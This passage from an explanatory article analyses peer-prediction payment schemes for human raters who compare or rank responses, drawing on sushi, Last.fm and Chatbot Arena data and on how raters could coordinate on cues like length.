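A response therefore beats the next one down 73% of the time, and the best beats the worst 88% of the time. Before anyone reports, Carol is equally likely to prefer X or Z. If Ann prefers X to Y and Ben prefers Y to Z, the probability that Carol prefers X to Z rises to 70%.

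In the mechanism, Ben agrees with Ann with probability 0.58 and Carol with probability 0.42. Ann earns 0.33 on average by reporting honestly and loses 0.33 on average by reversing her choice. A payment of 0.33 is equivalent to 0.16 on the scale of the earlier examples, slightly less than the 0.18 earned by two raters who are right 80% of the time on an evenly split question. The payments are about as noisy as before. Ann scores 2 with probability 0.29 and −2 with probability 0.13, and needs about 59 comparisons before her expected total is two standard deviations above zero.

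Strong transitivity is more than the mechanism needs. Suppose neighbouring responses have a margin of n, meaning the probability of winning minus that of losing, and the best and worst have a margin of f. Honest reporting then earns

(2/3) × n × (2f − n),

so it pays as long as f is more than half of n. Raters could even find all pairs equally hard. But in one of the paper's counterexamples, a response beats its neighbour 90% of the time while the best beats the worst only 60% of the time. The order is still transitive, but an honest rater loses 0.21 on average.

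### Tests on sushi and music

Chen and colleagues simulated payments using an existing survey in which people ranked ten kinds of sushi. They began with 249 women aged 30 to 49 who had mostly grown up in the same part of Japan and spent more than five minutes on the ranking. They chose women similar to one another to limit conflicts of taste. For each person, they drew three kinds of sushi and two peers 100 times and averaged the scores.

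They also tested the bonus and penalty on data from the music site Last.fm, covering 1,892 users and 12,704 friendships. This tested uniform dominance in general, not comparisons. Users reported whether they listened to an artist, gained points for agreeing with a friend, and lost points for agreeing with someone who wasn't a friend.

| Data | People | Average honest score | Share scoring above zero |
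|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi, first group | 249 | 0.137 | 76.3% |
| Sushi, everyone | 5,000 | 0.138 | 78.5% |
| Sushi, women and girls under 30 from the same area | 146 | 0.175 | 84.2% |
| Sushi, women aged 30 to 49 from Hokuriku | 23 | 0.105 | 69.6% |
| Last.fm, Lady Gaga | 1,892 | 0.37 | 76% |
| Last.fm, The Beatles | 1,892 | 0.137 | 68.5% |

When everyone reported at random in the sushi and Lady Gaga tests, only about half of them scored above zero. Someone who reported at random while the others were honest did worse than an honest person.

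The sushi result holds up even though the data don't fully fit the theory. Majority preferences in the first group were transitive for every set of three kinds of sushi, but strongly transitive for only 69% of these sets, compared with 77% in the whole survey. About a fifth of all respondents scored zero or less, but much of this could be chance. Even if everyone had the same expected score of 0.138, about one person in six would score zero or less after 100 draws.

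However, random reporting is an easy strategy to beat. The tests didn't include raters who know which kinds of sushi are popular and report the popular choice instead of their own. The theory rules out this strategy by assuming that all the items look alike beforehand, which is unlikely for familiar foods.

### Paying for agreement between rankings

In their 2026 paper on ordinal agreement, Chen and colleagues ask each rater to rank several items. Their scoring uses no penalty task. For every pair of items, a rater gains a point if a peer ranks the two in the same order and loses a point if not.

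Plain agreement failed on the forum because most posts were harmless, so a rater who thought a post was a violation still expected her peer to disagree. If raters instead compare two responses that look alike beforehand, neither order is more common than the other, so a rater who prefers X to Y has reason to expect her peer to prefer X too.

The mechanism replaces strong transitivity with a condition called stochastic order consistency. Suppose a rater scores each response, and two of the scores are in the right order. Swapping those two scores while keeping the others fixed must produce a less likely set of scores. The Thurstone model, which adds normally distributed noise to each item's quality, satisfies this condition. So does the Mallows model, in which a ranking is less likely the more pairs it reverses. For the same raters, the condition is stricter than strong transitivity, and noise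 with frequent extreme errors can violate it.

The condition applies to each rater separately, so raters can have different noise levels. The proof multiplies Ann's tendency to order a pair correctly by Ben's, much as the covariance formula multiplies two raters' factors. The product is positive if both do better than chance. If Ann orders a pair correctly 90% of the time and Ben only 60%, they still agree 58% of the time. By contrast, the 2024 mechanism's proof assumes that all raters are equally noisy.

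The guarantee is also stronger than one about average payments. If the other raters are honest, an honest rater is at least as likely as a dishonest one to reach any given score, a property called first-order stochastic dominance. So honesty is also best for a student who only needs a certain total for an A, or for anyone who dislikes risk.

The table continues the example with qualities 2, 1 and 0. It assumes that rankings follow the Plackett–Luce model, which gives each pair the same probabilities as Bradley–Terry, and that Ann is scored against one honest peer.

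| Ann's score | Probability if she is honest | Probability if she swaps her top two |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32% | 23% |
| At least 1 | 75% | 65% |
| At least −1 | 94% | 90% |

The proof corrects a dishonest ranking by swapping neighbouring items that are in the wrong order, one pair at a time. Each swap changes only one comparison, raising Ann's score by two for every peer who agrees with the correction and lowering it by two for every peer who disagrees. A majority in favour of the correction is at least as likely as an equally large majority against it, so each swap improves her chances of reaching any given score.

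Raters can also report only their top few items, sort items into tiers, or rank only some of the items. If they rank only some, the designer must score each rater against one randomly chosen peer, because adding up the scores from several peers can break the guarantee when those peers ranked different items. Suppose Ann ranks X first, Y second and Z third, and the others each compare one pair. The peers who compared X with Y and X with Z are reliable, but the one who compared Y with Z is nearly guessing. If Ann reports honestly, she contradicts both reliable peers when X is really the worst, so when the true order is Y, Z, X or Z, Y, X. If she swaps X and Y, she contradicts both only when the true order is Z, X, Y. Honesty therefore makes the lowest possible score more likely, although it still gives her a higher score on average.

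| | Original bonus and penalty | Comparisons (2024) | Rankings (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must look alike beforehand | Tasks | Items | Items |
| Raters needed for each pair of items | Two | One | Two |
| Condition on raters' judgments | Better than chance | Strong transitivity | Order consistency |
| Raters with different noise levels | Allowed for yes/no labels | Not covered | Allowed |
| Honesty is best for | Raters who care about the average | Raters who care about the average | Anyone who prefers a higher score |

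### Tests of the ranking mechanism

Chen and colleagues simulated 25 raters who ranked 30 items under the Thurstone and Mallows models. Across 600 trials, honest raters were more likely to reach any given score than raters who reported at random. Honest raters also did better than those who submitted a fixed ranking, reversed the true ranking, or partly shuffled it by swapping neighbouring items 15 times.

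In groups of 25 rankings from the sushi survey, the honest scores were higher overall, but not at every threshold. When the researchers gradually scrambled one person's ranking, her average score fell. In the two simulated models, once there were many items, the score also responded more clearly to a rater's noise than the alternatives did. One alternative, the 2024 mechanism, treated pairs of items as independent tasks, which wastes some of the information in a full ranking.

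The sushi test again leaves out the strategy of reporting the popular order. A rater can never earn less by reporting the ranking that agrees best with her peers than by reporting her own, and she will usually earn more. So a rater who roughly knows the popularity of each kind of sushi has a reason to report the popular order instead of her own.

### Can raters tell AI responses apart beforehand?

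Neither paper tested its mechanism on comparisons of AI outputs or used it to pay anyone. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* applies peer prediction to language models' answers, but without having raters compare those answers. We therefore have to infer whether the new mechanisms suit AI responses from their assumptions.

As before, a project can hide the models' names and shuffle the responses separately for each rater. If all raters see the responses in the same order and always prefer the earlier one, they average 0.67 under the comparison mechanism, twice what honest raters earn in the example. If each rater sees a separate random order, the same strategy earns them zero.

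Length remains visible after shuffling. Suppose the longer response is the better one in 65% of pairs, regardless of how far apart they are in quality:

| What the raters do | Comparisons | Rankings of three responses, per peer |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 0.33 | 1.0 |
| One goes by length, the others are honest | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| Everyone goes by length | 0.67 | 3.0 |

If only one rater chooses by length, that rater loses by doing so unless length identifies the better response in at least 80% of pairs. But if all raters choose by length, their choices are perfectly consistent and they earn the highest possible average reward. The same would happen if they all copied one language model's ranking. These mechanisms remove the problem of overlapping comparisons, but not the problem of raters relying on signals that take little effort to observe.

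The designer can reduce this risk by choosing a third response that is longer or shorter than both of the others. Raters who judge by length then never place it in the middle, so they earn nothing. With four responses of different lengths, this works for every pair except the longest and the shortest, or five of the six pairs. It also doesn't address other visible features, such as headings or tone.

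Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking mechanism works less well when raters can coordinate on something other than quality, such as the authors' institutions when ranking peer reviews. To prevent such coordination, they suggest shuffling and rephrasing the responses for each rater. Rephrasing could hide some cues, but it might also change what the raters are supposed to judge.

If raters sincerely share a bias, such as finding confident answers more convincing, honest reporting can still earn them the most, as with ordinary labels. But the payments reward raters for identifying the most appealing response, which may not be the most accurate.

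### Is there one underlying order?

Both mechanisms also assume that raters perceive the same order, apart from noise. In 2024, Chen and colleagues considered this assumption reasonable for the quality of language models' outputs, but not for polarised topics such as politics. The disagreement in MultiPref suggests that ordinary preference data can also violate it.

Opposite tastes have the same effect as with yes/no labels. Suppose 70% of raters perceive one order of quality among the three responses and 30% perceive the reverse. Under the comparison mechanism, honest majority raters earn 0.13 on average and honest minority raters lose 0.13. Under the ranking mechanism, the figures are 0.40 and −0.40 per peer. Under either mechanism, a minority rater earns more by reversing her reports.

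Honest raters can lose under the comparison mechanism even when their tastes are not opposite. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) gives an example with three people who each have consistent preferences. Two of them prefer the first response to the second, two prefer the second to the third, and two prefer the third to the first. If the designer draws raters at random from such a population, honest raters lose an average of 0.22. Each would earn 0.22 by reversing her choices while the others stayed honest.

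A few cycles in real data don't prove that this is happening, because noise also produces them. In the example with qualities 2, 1 and 0, three honest raters produce a cycle 13% of the time. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports cycles in 4.7% of tests with GPT-4o as the judge of long answers to questions, 12.2% with Llama-4 and 15.3% with Gemini-2.5. Rates of this size could come from a single order with some noise.

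Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, separated the two explanations by asking seven open models to compare the same items many times. The items were jokes, people in moral dilemmas, cities and isotopes. In nearly all cases, the models violated strong transitivity more than noise around any single order could explain. For example, when asked whom a runaway car should hit, one model chose hitting a male athlete over hitting a male executive, and the executive over an old woman, but strongly preferred hitting the old woman to hitting the athlete. The violations remained when the researchers held the wording and order of the options fixed.

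A mixture of several orders often predicted the models' choices better than a single order did. Human answers to the moral dilemmas also fitted a mixture, with the equivalent of about 2.6 equally common orders. None of the items were AI responses, but the results are a reason for caution about using language models as raters.

If there are several groups of raters, the designer needs to know which group each rater belongs to. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a result that pairwise choices can't reveal hidden types of rater and that rankings of at least three responses are necessary. The ranking mechanism collects such rankings, but it gives raters with minority tastes a reason to hide those tastes.

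### Comparing models instead of responses

The comparison mechanism could also treat the models as the items. Ann would compare responses from models X and Y to her own question, while Ben and Carol compared each of those models with Z on their own questions. The mechanism could then score users who rate responses to their own prompts, which ordinary peer prediction can't do. If the models are anonymous, users also have less reason to expect one of them to win.

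The best evidence on whether models have a consistent order comes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous models. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.8 million of its votes in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*. The log-odds were 1.37 times as large as Bradley–Terry predicts between versions of the same model, and 1.26 times as large between different sizes of one generation. For example, Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their decisive votes, while their results against other models implied 60.3%. Similar models also tied more often, and the comparison mechanism has no option for a tie.

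This violates the Bradley–Terry model and can also violate strong transitivity. Suppose a new version of a model scores 0.5 above the old version, which scores 0.1 above an unrelated model. With the 1.37 multiplier, the new version beats the old one 66% of the time but beats the unrelated model, the weakest of the three, only 65% of the time. Honest raters would still earn a positive amount on average, because the mechanism tolerates small violations.

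Noise is a bigger obstacle, because a vote on one prompt is weak evidence of which model is better overall. If each of three models beats the next one down 60% of the time and Bradley–Terry holds, an honest rater earns 0.076 per comparison on average and needs about 1,300 comparisons before her expected total is two standard deviations above zero.

Users can also still see the style of each answer. If one model usually writes longer answers than another, users who always vote for the longer answer will rank the models consistently and can earn more than honest users. *RSI Arena* (2026) estimates the effect of style separately from each model's strength, which can correct a leaderboard but doesn't change what users earn for voting based on style.
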